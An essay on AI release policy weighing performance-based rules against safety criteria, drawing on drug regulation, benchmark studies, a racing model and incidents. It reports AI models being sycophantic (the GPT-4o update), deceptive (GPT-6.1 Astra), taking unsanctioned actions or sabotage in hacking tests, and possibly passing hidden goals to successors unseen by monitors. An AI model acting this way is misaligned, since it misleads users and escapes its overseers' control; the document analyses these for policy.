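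Developers do not need the Commission's approval to publish a model in Europe. The Commission can restrict a dangerous model afterwards or order the developer to withdraw or recall it. These measures could work for a model behind an API but not for weights people have already downloaded.

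## Arguments for requiring superior performance

Safety tests leave a lot to the developer's judgment, so there is some appeal in a simpler rule under which developers publish a model only if it outperforms those people can already use. No major developer appears to have adopted this rule, and few people have defended it in print, so part of the case for it must come from arguments made for other purposes.

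Most of the arguments for requiring superior performance, if sound, show that it is necessary for publication, meaning that a developer should withhold any model without it. None shows that it is sufficient, because the best model available can still be too dangerous to publish.

### No benefit without an improvement

1. Publishing a model adds some risk of accident or misuse.
2. A developer should add to the public's risk only in return for an added benefit.
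3. A model that is no better than those already available adds no benefit.
4. Therefore a developer should publish a model only if it is better than those already available.

This argument is a reconstruction, and nobody seems to have defended it for AI models in quite this form. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defends a weaker version. It classifies 283 reported cases from 2012 to 2021 in which AI or data-driven products did harm by failing to work. It also describes Michigan's MIDAS system, which falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment fraud. The paper argues that weighing costs against benefits makes sense only for a product that works, and that one that doesn't "does not deserve its spot on the market". It calls adequate assessment of whether a product works a "minimum requirement" for mass deployment. This is only a minimum standard,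 so a chatbot that answers reliably would meet it even if ten others answered better.

US drug law has a similar floor. According to *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006), manufacturers have had to show that their drugs are safe since 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed 107 people, but have had to show that they are effective only since 1962. Before then, the government took a man to court for selling Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed, as a diabetes treatment. The government presented the death certificates of diabetics who had taken Banbar, but the jury found for the seller. An ineffective drug can do serious harm even if it isn't toxic, because people may take it instead of something that works.

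In its draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats effectiveness as "necessary but not sufficient" for approval. The agency must also find that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and a riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit. The same principle would set a higher performance bar for an AI model that is good at hacking than for one that isn't.

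But the law does not require a new drug to be better than existing ones. A manufacturer can compare its drug with a placebo. Citeline's *Comparative Confusion*, a trade-press article about opioids, reports that the FDA cannot legally demand comparative data for approval. European practice is similar. *The evidence base for psychotropic drugs approved by the European Medicines Agency* found no evidence of superiority over an existing drug in 21 of 26 approvals. Germany, France and some other countries compare drugs after approval, when they decide what to pay, as *The use of appropriate, inappropriate and no comparators in efficacy trials* explains. The drug analogy therefore supports requiring a new model to provide a benefit, but not a greater benefit than existing models.

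From 1938 until 1994, Norway's medical need clause let its regulator reject a new drug that met no medical need or was no better than those on sale. *Whatever happened to the Norwegian medical need clause?* (Brooks and Geyer, 2016) reports that Norway rejected about 40% of applications between 1981 and 1983, and that the clause played a part in 60% of those rejections, or roughly a quarter of all applications. Norway gave up the clause to join the European common market, not because the clause had failed.

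Norwegian doctors could still apply for a special licence to use an unapproved drug, and in 1977 they obtained 16,000 such licences. In some large regional hospitals, these drugs made up as much as a fifth of spending on medicines. It seems that quite a few drugs outside the approved list were useful to some people. The premise that a model no better than its rivals adds no benefit has the same problem, because such a model could also be useful to some people.

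A weaker model may be cheaper, more private or open. Commey cites estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute that one long hacking exercise would cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. A security team with a small budget might run the cheapest model 70 times for the price of one run with the most expensive. When Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyze the July break-in, running the model on its own machines also kept the evidence away from outside companies. US drug law similarly encourages generic drugs, which appeal to buyers because of their price. Since 1984, makers have had to show that a generic is equivalent to the original drug.

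One reply is to count price, privacy and openness as ways a model can be better. The Norwegian regulator did something similar when it treated generics as unnecessary unless they were cheaper. *A New Approach to Psychiatric Drug Approval in Europe* proposes that new psychiatric drugs should have to beat existing ones on effectiveness, acceptability or safety. This reply keeps the premise but makes the rule much easier to satisfy, since nearly every model is the best choice for some group of users. To have any effect, the rule would have to require developers to name those users and show that they benefit.

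Another weakness of the argument is that, by marginal-risk reasoning, a model that adds no benefit because equivalents are already available may also add very little risk. The argument is strongest against a model that matches its rivals in ability but has worse safeguards. If the argument is sound, superior performance in this wide sense is necessary for publication but not sufficient, since the benefit must still be worth the risk.

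### A criterion that outsiders can check

1. A release criterion should depend on facts that outsiders can check.
2. Outsiders can measure how well a model performs.
3. Outsiders cannot measure whether a model is safe enough, and have to rely on the developer's judgment.
4. Therefore a release criterion should depend on performance.

Another argument can be reconstructed partly from the work of Raji and colleagues. They acknowledge that people can dispute what counts as accurate, but think that claims about whether a product works are often easier to measure than other claims about its harms. Such claims are also easier to enforce. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive anyone. Early cases against quack medicines failed because they required such proof. Buyers can also rely on implied warranties that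 a product is fit for its ordinary purpose.

There is good evidence for the premise that safety is hard to measure. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Three of the tests had usable results for the same 18 models but ranked them quite differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how far an agent gets with harmful tasks. On R-Judge, where models label records of agents' behavior as safe or unsafe, it recognized only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of any model. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent.

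R-Judge's headline score has a flaw of its own. The score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records really are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

With $\pi = 0.527$, that comes to 0.690, which is higher than the values for five of the 21 models that gave valid answers. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that the tests are invalid, since the tests measure different behaviors. But a developer free to choose its safety test could choose one that its model happens to pass.

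The difference between checking performance and checking safety is smaller than this suggests. Independent evaluators disagreed about whether GPT-6 Astra was the best model in the world, and one of them changed its answer within a week. In 2018, Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese into English as accurately as people do, but according to Raji and colleagues, outside researchers soon found that this did not hold for whole documents or against expert translators. Outsiders can also measure some aspects of safety. The AI Security Institute counted Astra's simulated attacks on outside targets, and anyone with access to a model can check a limit such as "complies with no more than 2% of these requests".

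A defender of the argument could reply that ordinary use corrects mistakes about performance. Programmers notice within days if a new model writes poor code, whereas a dangerous failure that happens once in a million uses could go unnoticed for a long time. This difference is real, but the correction comes only after publication. The argument is also a reason to require some measurable standard of performance, not superiority in particular. A fixed score is easier to check than a lead over a rival, which depends on two models and on how the tester runs both. Nor does the argument show that good performance is sufficient for publication, because measuring exactly how well a model writes code does not measure how dangerous it is.

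### Fewer releases and more time

1. If developers may publish only superior models, they will publish fewer of them.
2. Fewer releases mean fewer occasions for harm and more time to test each model.
3. Therefore developers should publish only superior models.

This argument is also a reconstruction, since no one is known to have made it for AI. Its first premise is plausible, because 11 major developers made 139 releases in 2025, or one every two and a half days, and most of those models cannot have been the best available. Norway's clause kept the number of drugs down, as expected. Brooks and Geyer cite a count of about 2,200 products on the Norwegian market, compared with between 7,000 and 25,000 in European countries outside the Nordic region. The clause also saved time, because the regulator stopped evaluating a drug when it saw no medical need for it and could move on to more important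 applications. A safety institute that has three days for each model would welcome a similar rule.

Fewer products may not mean less harm, because harm also depends on how much people use them. Drug sales in Norway rose about 50%, from 777 million daily doses in 1988 to 1,162 million in 1997, and the clause was in force for most of that time. If a rule removed the weaker AI models from the market, their users would probably send the same requests to the stronger ones. A flaw in one of the remaining models would then affect more people. A team that must beat a rival also has a reason to hurry, since the rival may soon publish something better.

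The reply is that people can know each item on a short list better. Norwegian doctors had fewer drugs to keep track of, and in 2013, after the clause had ended, the country's medicines agency blamed some wrong prescriptions on confusion among the many new treatments. Evaluators could likewise learn more about each of ten models than about each of a hundred, and there would be fewer sets of weights to steal. But a minimum testing period or a cap on the number of releases would provide these advantages more directly, without excluding a safe and cheap model because it ranks tenth. If the argument is sound, it supports requiring superior performance as a way to limit the number of published models. The safety gain comes from the extra testing, so superior performance would not justify publishing a model that had skipped the tests.

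### Whether more capable models are safer

1. More capable models tend to be safer.
2. A model that outperforms others is more capable than they are.
3. Therefore developers should publish only models that outperform others, because these will tend to be safer.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) reject what they call the default assumption, that safety improves along with ability. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including exam questions, mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They calculated the score with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models. They then measured the correlation between the models' rankings on capability and on safety tests, where 100% means the rankings are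 identical and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Test | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resists tricks for getting past its safeguards | −28% to −43% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | −50% |
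| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP | Knows less that would help make weapons or attack computers | −81% to −88% |

Ren and colleagues interpret the positive correlations as a defect in the tests rather than as support for the argument. A model needs knowledge to recognize a moral problem or a misconception, so a test of either largely measures capability. A company could train a bigger model, report a higher ETHICS score and present it as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing". Tests of how models behave mostly correlated negatively with capability. WMDP is a special case because a model loses points on it for knowing more.

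The strongest models in that study, such as Llama 3 70B, are now far behind current ones, and later results are more mixed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores. But half of the safety score depended on how little dangerous biology knowledge a model had, so capable models were bound to lose points. The paper also compared dangerous knowledge with how often models refused harmful requests, and the two seemed to be independent.

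*PropensityBench* (2025) measured how far models, acting as agents, tended toward dangerous conduct in areas such as hacking. The correlation between a model's safety and its rating on the Arena leaderboard was only about 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the chance that the higher-rated of two models is also the safer one is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.10)}{\pi} \approx 53\%,$$

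which is barely better than tossing a coin. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the best ratings and one of the worst safety results, while Claude 4 Sonnet was safer than most of the models rated above it.

The best recent evidence for the argument is *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tested agents on long computer tasks. Models that were better at following instructions were generally safer, especially those with private weights. Some open-weight models still took unsafe steps or acted on unchecked assumptions. The safety rate excluded runs where the agent failed to carry out the task.

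Wang and colleagues measured models' capability with two knowledge tests and compared it with several other outcomes for the same models. Capability had a correlation of +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and close to zero with resisting jailbreaks. When they added newer models, for a total of about 40, the two safety correlations changed to −0.16 and +0.34, respectively, but the uncertainty is large enough that both changes may be due to chance. Models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety from one company to another, which suggests that a developer's training methods may matter more for safety than its models' general ability.

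*HEARSAYBENCH* (October 2026) scores more recent models' answers to scenarios about human rights. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most capable model by a wide margin but was hardly safer than Kimi K2.6, which scored more than a point lower on capability.

A defender could claim only that more capable systems cause fewer accidents. Ren and colleagues accept that such systems are less likely to cause random accidents, although they could do more harm if used maliciously, and the *LPS-Bench* result fits that distinction. However, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which people expected to be a big improvement, because it was more deceptive than its predecessor. On the evidence so far, capability is a poor guide to safety. If the correlation were strong, requiring superior performance might be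 sensible where nobody could test safety directly, but it would not be sufficient, because some capable models would still behave badly.

### Public access to the strongest models

1. Outsiders can find a model's flaws and prepare defenses against it only if they can use it.
2. The strongest models could do the most damage, so they are the most important to study.
3. Attackers will soon have equally strong models whatever the developer does.
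4. Therefore developers should publish their strongest models.

In this argument, superior performance is a reason to publish a model, while a weaker model is only less worth studying. Meta has made a related case for its open-weight Llama models, partly on security grounds. Commey considers the security claim unproven because additional users add protection only if they implement defenses.

Researchers don't always need public access, since a developer can give selected outsiders a model before or instead of publishing it. Such access has often been limited. Apollo Research, for example, had three days with GPT-6 Astra. The volunteers who maintain a piece of software may also know things about it that a central team doesn't. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks software flaws found with AI and passes them on to defenders. The announcement did not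 include data on how quickly those flaws are fixed.

Whether attackers will soon catch up is harder to judge. The AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If attackers have to wait for open weights, keeping a model private delays them by months, which could be enough time to fix many flaws. But the evidence includes only a handful of long exercises, and the institute considers their results weaker evidence than those from 70 narrower tasks. A particular attacker may also need more or less time than the gap between open and closed models suggests.

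In Commey's model of withholding, the effect of publishing an AI model depends heavily on how long attackers and defenders would otherwise take to find a substitute. Suppose the AI model is equally useful to both, but attackers would need five years on average to find a substitute and defenders only eight months. Publishing it today would then increase attackers' expected capability a year from now by 3.7 times as much as defenders'.

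The argument is better when the attacker is a government that already has an equivalent model. Withholding then does nothing to that attacker and deprives defenders of a tool. But publication would also help criminals who have no substitute, and nobody can recall the weights. In this case, Commey finds that publishing open weights with safeguards is better than keeping the model behind an API only if

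$$\Delta b + \Delta h_D - \Delta m > \rho\,\Delta I.$$

Here $\Delta b$ is the yearly gain from wider use, $\Delta h_D$ the yearly harm that defenders prevent, $\Delta m$ the yearly harm from additional criminals, and $\Delta I$ the one-time expected loss from being unable to recall the weights. The discount rate $\rho$ turns that loss into a yearly equivalent.

With invented values of 3, 4 and 5 for the yearly terms and Commey's illustrative discount rate of 0.35, the left side is 2. The developer should publish if the one-time loss is 5, which makes the right side 1.75, but not if the loss is 8, which makes it 2.8. The formula doesn't include a model's rank among its rivals. That rank may affect the gains from publishing, but a developer can't estimate $\Delta m$ or $\Delta I$ without assessing the model's risks.

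## Arguments against performance criteria and for safety criteria

If developers could publish only models that outperform competing models, the public would get the models that are best at writing code, carrying out long plans and recalling science. These abilities also help people attack computers or make weapons.

### Better models can do more harm

1. The abilities that raise a model's benchmark scores also raise the harm it could do.
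2. Under a superiority rule, developers publish the highest-scoring models and withhold the rest.
3. Therefore a superiority rule tends to put the potentially most harmful models on the market.

The best evidence for the first premise is that Ren and colleagues found correlations of 81% to 88% between models' dangerous knowledge and their general capability. If both qualities are normally distributed among ten models, the most capable model will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in capability, so with a correlation of $r$ it will on average be $1.54r$ standard deviations above the mean in dangerous knowledge. For correlations of 81% to 88%, that is 1.2 to 1.4 standard deviations, whereas a model picked at random would on average be at the mean.

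One objection to performance criteria is that safeguards can improve along with ability. GPT-6 Astra was about 3.4 times as good as GPT-5.6 Sol at exploiting recent software flaws, but only about a fifth as likely to be tricked into helping with cyberattacks. If risk were simply ability multiplied by the chance of being tricked, Astra's would be 30% lower than Sol's, or 47% higher using the lower of OpenAI's two scores for Sol's ability. This calculation is much too crude to estimate real risk, partly because OpenAI gave Astra more access in its early tests of attacking ability than ordinary users get. But it shows that a more capable model can be less risky, and that a small change in testing can reverse the result.

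A defender of the superiority rule can't rely on this objection, though, because the rule doesn't require any check of safeguards. A requirement that developers check whether safeguards have kept up with ability is a safety criterion.

### Racing to be first

1. Safety work costs a developer time or performance.
2. If only the leading model may go to the public, a developer that falls slightly behind loses most of the reward for its work.
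3. Therefore a superiority rule gives developers a stronger reason to cut safety work.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of pressure mathematically. In the model, $n$ teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

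A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if another team's AI works. The "enmity" $e$ measures how much the team minds losing. At $e = 0$ it doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When $\mu$ is large, skill affects a team's score more than skipping precautions does, because skipping them all adds only one point.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case it has added $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster, at a cost of $\varepsilon/n$. The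 gain and the cost are equal when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If each team knows only its own capability $x$, the equilibrium safety level is $s = x/(en - e + 1)$. If all capabilities are public, only the best team's lead $\Delta$ over the second-best matters. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the runner-up has to lower its safety to $s - \Delta$, which is then also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is $s(1-e)$. The two payoffs are equal when $s = \Delta/e$, so this is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. In all three cases, safety is capped at 1.

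The formulas by Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster when $\mu = 2$.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, $e = 1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, $e = 1$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely. More teams usually do too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. For example, when the importance of skill is $\mu = 4$ and enmity is $e = 0.5$, going from two such teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. The risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues.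 It is usually highest when every team's capability is public, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions, but when enmity and $\mu$ are both low, public information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

A superiority rule would probably make two of these conditions worse. It would make losing more damaging, which has the same effect as raising $e$, and it would require developers to know how their rivals' models perform. A safety criterion that applied to every team would instead set a minimum for $s$.

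Not all of the model's assumptions fit AI developers in 2026. Safety work does take time and computing power, as OpenAI's September pause and its monitoring show. But customers also want agents that stay within their instructions, so some safety work improves the product. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls this kind of competition a "race to the top" but warns that commercial incentives can also cause the opposite.

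The assumption that one company will win fits the evidence poorly so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all announced leading models in September 2026, and the lead can change from month to month. A single winner would be more likely if AI sped up AI research so much that nobody could catch the leader. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects companies to earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling more of what they have now.

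Enmity ($e$) varies among competitors. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which implies a high $e$ between countries. But *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, two of Amodei's competitors, endorsed his September call for a slowdown.

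Information about models is only partly public, since anyone can look up a published model's scores but developers hide much of what they know about unreleased ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this information could speed up other developers. This concern differs from the one in the race model, where merely knowing that a rival is close makes a team less careful.

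The model also assumes that a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for everyone else. That is reasonable if the disaster ends civilization, but after an ordinary data breach the developer keeps most of its revenue, so it has less reason to be careful than the model predicts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

1. When a developer trains a model to do well on a measure, qualities that the measure leaves out can get worse.
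2. Every performance measure leaves out some qualities that matter to people's safety.
3. Therefore a developer that relies on performance alone will sometimes publish a model that has become more harmful.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of such a case. Since May 2024, the company had released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The next one combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in check.

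Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.6 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.95. If feedback has weight $w$ and the main signal $1 - w$, the honest answer scores $0.9 - 0.3w$ overall and the flattering one $0.6 + 0.35w$. The flattering answer scores higher once $w$ passes about 0.46. A team could make several small changes that are each harmless and still cross that threshold.

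The updated model did well in OpenAI's fixed tests, including most of those for behavior. OpenAI then compared the old and new versions on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new one. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress, and no launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers who had talked to the model said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and user results and launched it.

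OpenAI began rolling out the new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

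The user comparison was weaker evidence than it looked, because it measured the same kind of approval that the update had trained the model to win. It was also small, so it could easily miss rare harms. If the new version seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 5,000 users would have a 61% chance of including no such case, but a release to 500 million users would seriously harm about 50,000 of them.

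OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and changed its rules. Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can now block a launch even if the user comparison looks good and the only evidence of a problem is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. The company also added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It had barely announced the April update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it promised to explain even small updates in future.

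The update also passed OpenAI's safety tests, so the episode counts against those tests as well as against performance criteria. But the testers' unease could have stopped the launch under a rule that required evidence of acceptable behavior, though not under one that required users to prefer the new version. The rules OpenAI adopted afterwards are safety criteria in this broader sense, and its refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of deception is consistent with them.

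### Harm to people who never use the model

1. A published model can harm people who did not choose to use it.
2. The developer's benchmark scores and revenue do not count most of this harm.
3. Therefore someone has to assess the harm separately before the developer publishes the model.

A user who dislikes a chatbot can switch to another, but an unsafe model can also harm people who aren't its developer's customers, such as the maintainers of the software that Mythos 5 tried to sabotage. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that the AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests. Millar lists other cases, including Google's announcement that Gemini had hacked three companies' systems in May 2026, and an Anthropic report on people who bypassed Claude's safeguards to carry out cyberattacks and mass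 surveillance.

Suppose publishing a model would earn the developer $200 million, benefit users by another $100 million and cause $500 million in expected damage to outsiders. Society would lose $200 million overall. If courts made the developer pay for 10% of the damage, the developer would still gain $150 million, so it would publish. A better-performing model might increase the developer's earnings and the benefit to users without reducing the damage to outsiders.

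Some economists would prefer to make developers liable for more of the damage their models cause. That would help with moderate harms, but no company could pay for a pandemic, and victims often can't prove which model an attacker used. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that companies' internal judgment should not be the only control on technology that can find thousands of flaws in shared systems. For now, it recommends independent auditing and more disclosure, neither of which requires making the model widely available.

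Publication can also benefit outsiders in ways the developer doesn't count. For example, a hospital can protect its patients by using a model to secure its network. A safety criterion that considered only uncounted harms would be biased against publication.

### Vague limits and competitive pressure

1. A criterion restrains a developer only if people can tell when the developer has broken it, and only if the developer keeps it when doing so is costly.
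2. Safety criteria are often vague, and developers can rewrite them.
3. Therefore safety criteria often fail to restrain developers.

Even a numerical threshold can be vague. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns whether AI has doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

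METR then estimated the pace itself, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a result of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR attributed only part of the speed-up to AI. Nobody could have used these figures to show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on.

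On November 10, Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had reported in a system card that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the filing refers to the company's research as a whole and the system card to a single model.

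The usual reply is that a developer doesn't need to be certain before it acts. OpenAI treated Astra as Critical before it had proof, and Anthropic's November decision was also early. This is a good way to handle uncertain measurements, but it means the company largely decides when a threshold takes effect. Performance criteria are not obviously clearer, given how long people argued over whether Astra was the best model in the world.

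Anthropic has already dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and the race model predicts that a team acting alone will lose ground by keeping such a promise. Axios quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, as saying that a temporary pause by one company is not enough. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements between teams, which would let every team be more careful without losing its place in the race.

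People disagree about how wide an agreement has to be. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that the United States could make the risks very small mostly by slowing its own companies. Lifland himself thinks this would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international deal. If he is right, a safety criterion that binds only American developers will weaken once Chinese developers catch up. A performance criterion would not solve this problem, because a company can lower a performance standard just as easily.

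### The cost of waiting

1. Withholding a useful model deprives people of its benefits.
2. The harm that a developer hopes to prevent is uncertain and may never happen.
3. Therefore a safety criterion can cost more than it saves.

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. That progress depends mainly on how fast AI and medicine develop, and only slightly on whether one model is released in May or July. But delays add up, and even two months matters to some patients.

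Safeguards can also reduce a model's benefits after publication. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work and long tasks that seem unrelated to security. When a monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT, the user can review the action and continue, but a task sent through the API stops. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues more broadly that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can build a computer that is impossible to misuse. It concludes that developers who insist on safety will offer the public a restricted service and keep the much more powerful original, which concentrates power in their hands.

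One argument for delaying publication is that people can usually make up for a delay and often can't undo a catastrophe. But a delay is useful only if the company uses it to lower the risk, for example by fixing its safeguards. If the company just waits for two months, it publishes an equally risky model two months later. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people train, test and protect a model.

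### Withheld models inside the company

1. A safety criterion for publication does not stop a company from using a withheld model itself.
2. A model can do serious harm inside the company.
3. Therefore withholding a model from the public does not make it safe, and may leave outsiders unaware of what it can do.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that staff could misuse an unpublished model, that the model could act against its developer's wishes, and that someone could steal its weights. The second of these happened in the break-in at Hugging Face. In Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), Alan Chan and another researcher warn that companies have often not deployed safeguards for internal use.

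*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay, advises against delaying publication unless the company also slows down development and internal use. A company uses its newest model to help build the next one. If the first model secretly has bad goals, it may pass them on to a successor that is capable enough to take over, and by the time anyone tests that successor for publication, it could be too late. Meanwhile, the public, governments and outside researchers know only the weaker models on sale. For example, Anthropic's staff began using Mythos on February 24, and four months later the company still had not released it to the public.

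Brinton's post *If it's not safe for the public* (November 24, 2026) responds to this concern by proposing that AI companies may use only publicly released models for their internal research. Brinton thinks the delay between internal use and release hides progress and makes the race worse. Under the rule, a company could still sell its models, and the United States could keep its lead over China. However, Brinton doubts that the rule alone would slow progress enough.

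Brinton estimated the gap by using METR's chart to compare Anthropic's best internal model with its best public one on each day from late February to late September. Brinton counted internal models from the date when most employees could use them. The average gap was about 5 points on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, or 5.4 when Brinton accounted for the period when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable. Five points is about the difference between consecutive versions of Claude Sonnet. The estimate covers seven months at one company, and a company that publishes less often could have a much larger gap.

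Patel proposes a similar rule, under which a model would have to be in public use for 90 days before it could help build its successor. This amends a proposal by Amodei for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days without publication. Patel argues that if a company can't trust its monitors to catch a model helping a stranger make a bioweapon, it can't trust them to catch the model sabotaging its successor.

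That argument is persuasive about monitors, but some dangers come from users. A model that explains how to make a virus might be quite safe with a few hundred engineers but very unsafe with the public. Brinton's rule would forbid useful research with such a model, or give the company a strong motive to publish it. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but considers its effect over the next several years unclear.

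The rule also needs a definition of "the same model". Patel would let Anthropic use Mythos internally once Fable, the version with more safeguards, is public. But users of Fable learn little about how Mythos behaves without those safeguards.

A different remedy is to test models before internal use. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a company file a digital fingerprint of a model's weights with an auditor, then wait at least ten days, and eventually up to 90, before using the model for anything except safety tests. This gives nobody a reason to publish a dangerous model, though it does less to inform the public. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act may also apply to models a company never releases.

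The objection is strong against a safety criterion that applies only at publication, but much weaker against reviews like OpenAI's, which a model must also pass before employees can use it.

### Safety as a veto, performance as a reason

The two kinds of criterion can do different jobs. Under a combined rule, a developer publishes a model in a given form only if

1. every serious risk from that form of release is within a limit set beforehand, and
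2. the model offers identifiable users some benefit they can't already get, such as better results, a lower price or more privacy.

A model that fails the safety condition is not published, however large its benefits. A safe model that offers too little benefit also stays unpublished, because there is no reason to accept even its small risk. If several forms of release meet both conditions, the developer chooses the most useful one.

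The hard case is a model slightly over the risk limit that would bring large medical benefits. Suppose, with invented figures, that the limit is a 0.01% chance per year of a catastrophe that kills a million people, and that the model's risk is 0.012% if anyone can use it through an API. The rule would forbid general access even though such access would save 1,000 lives a month through better diagnosis and drug research.

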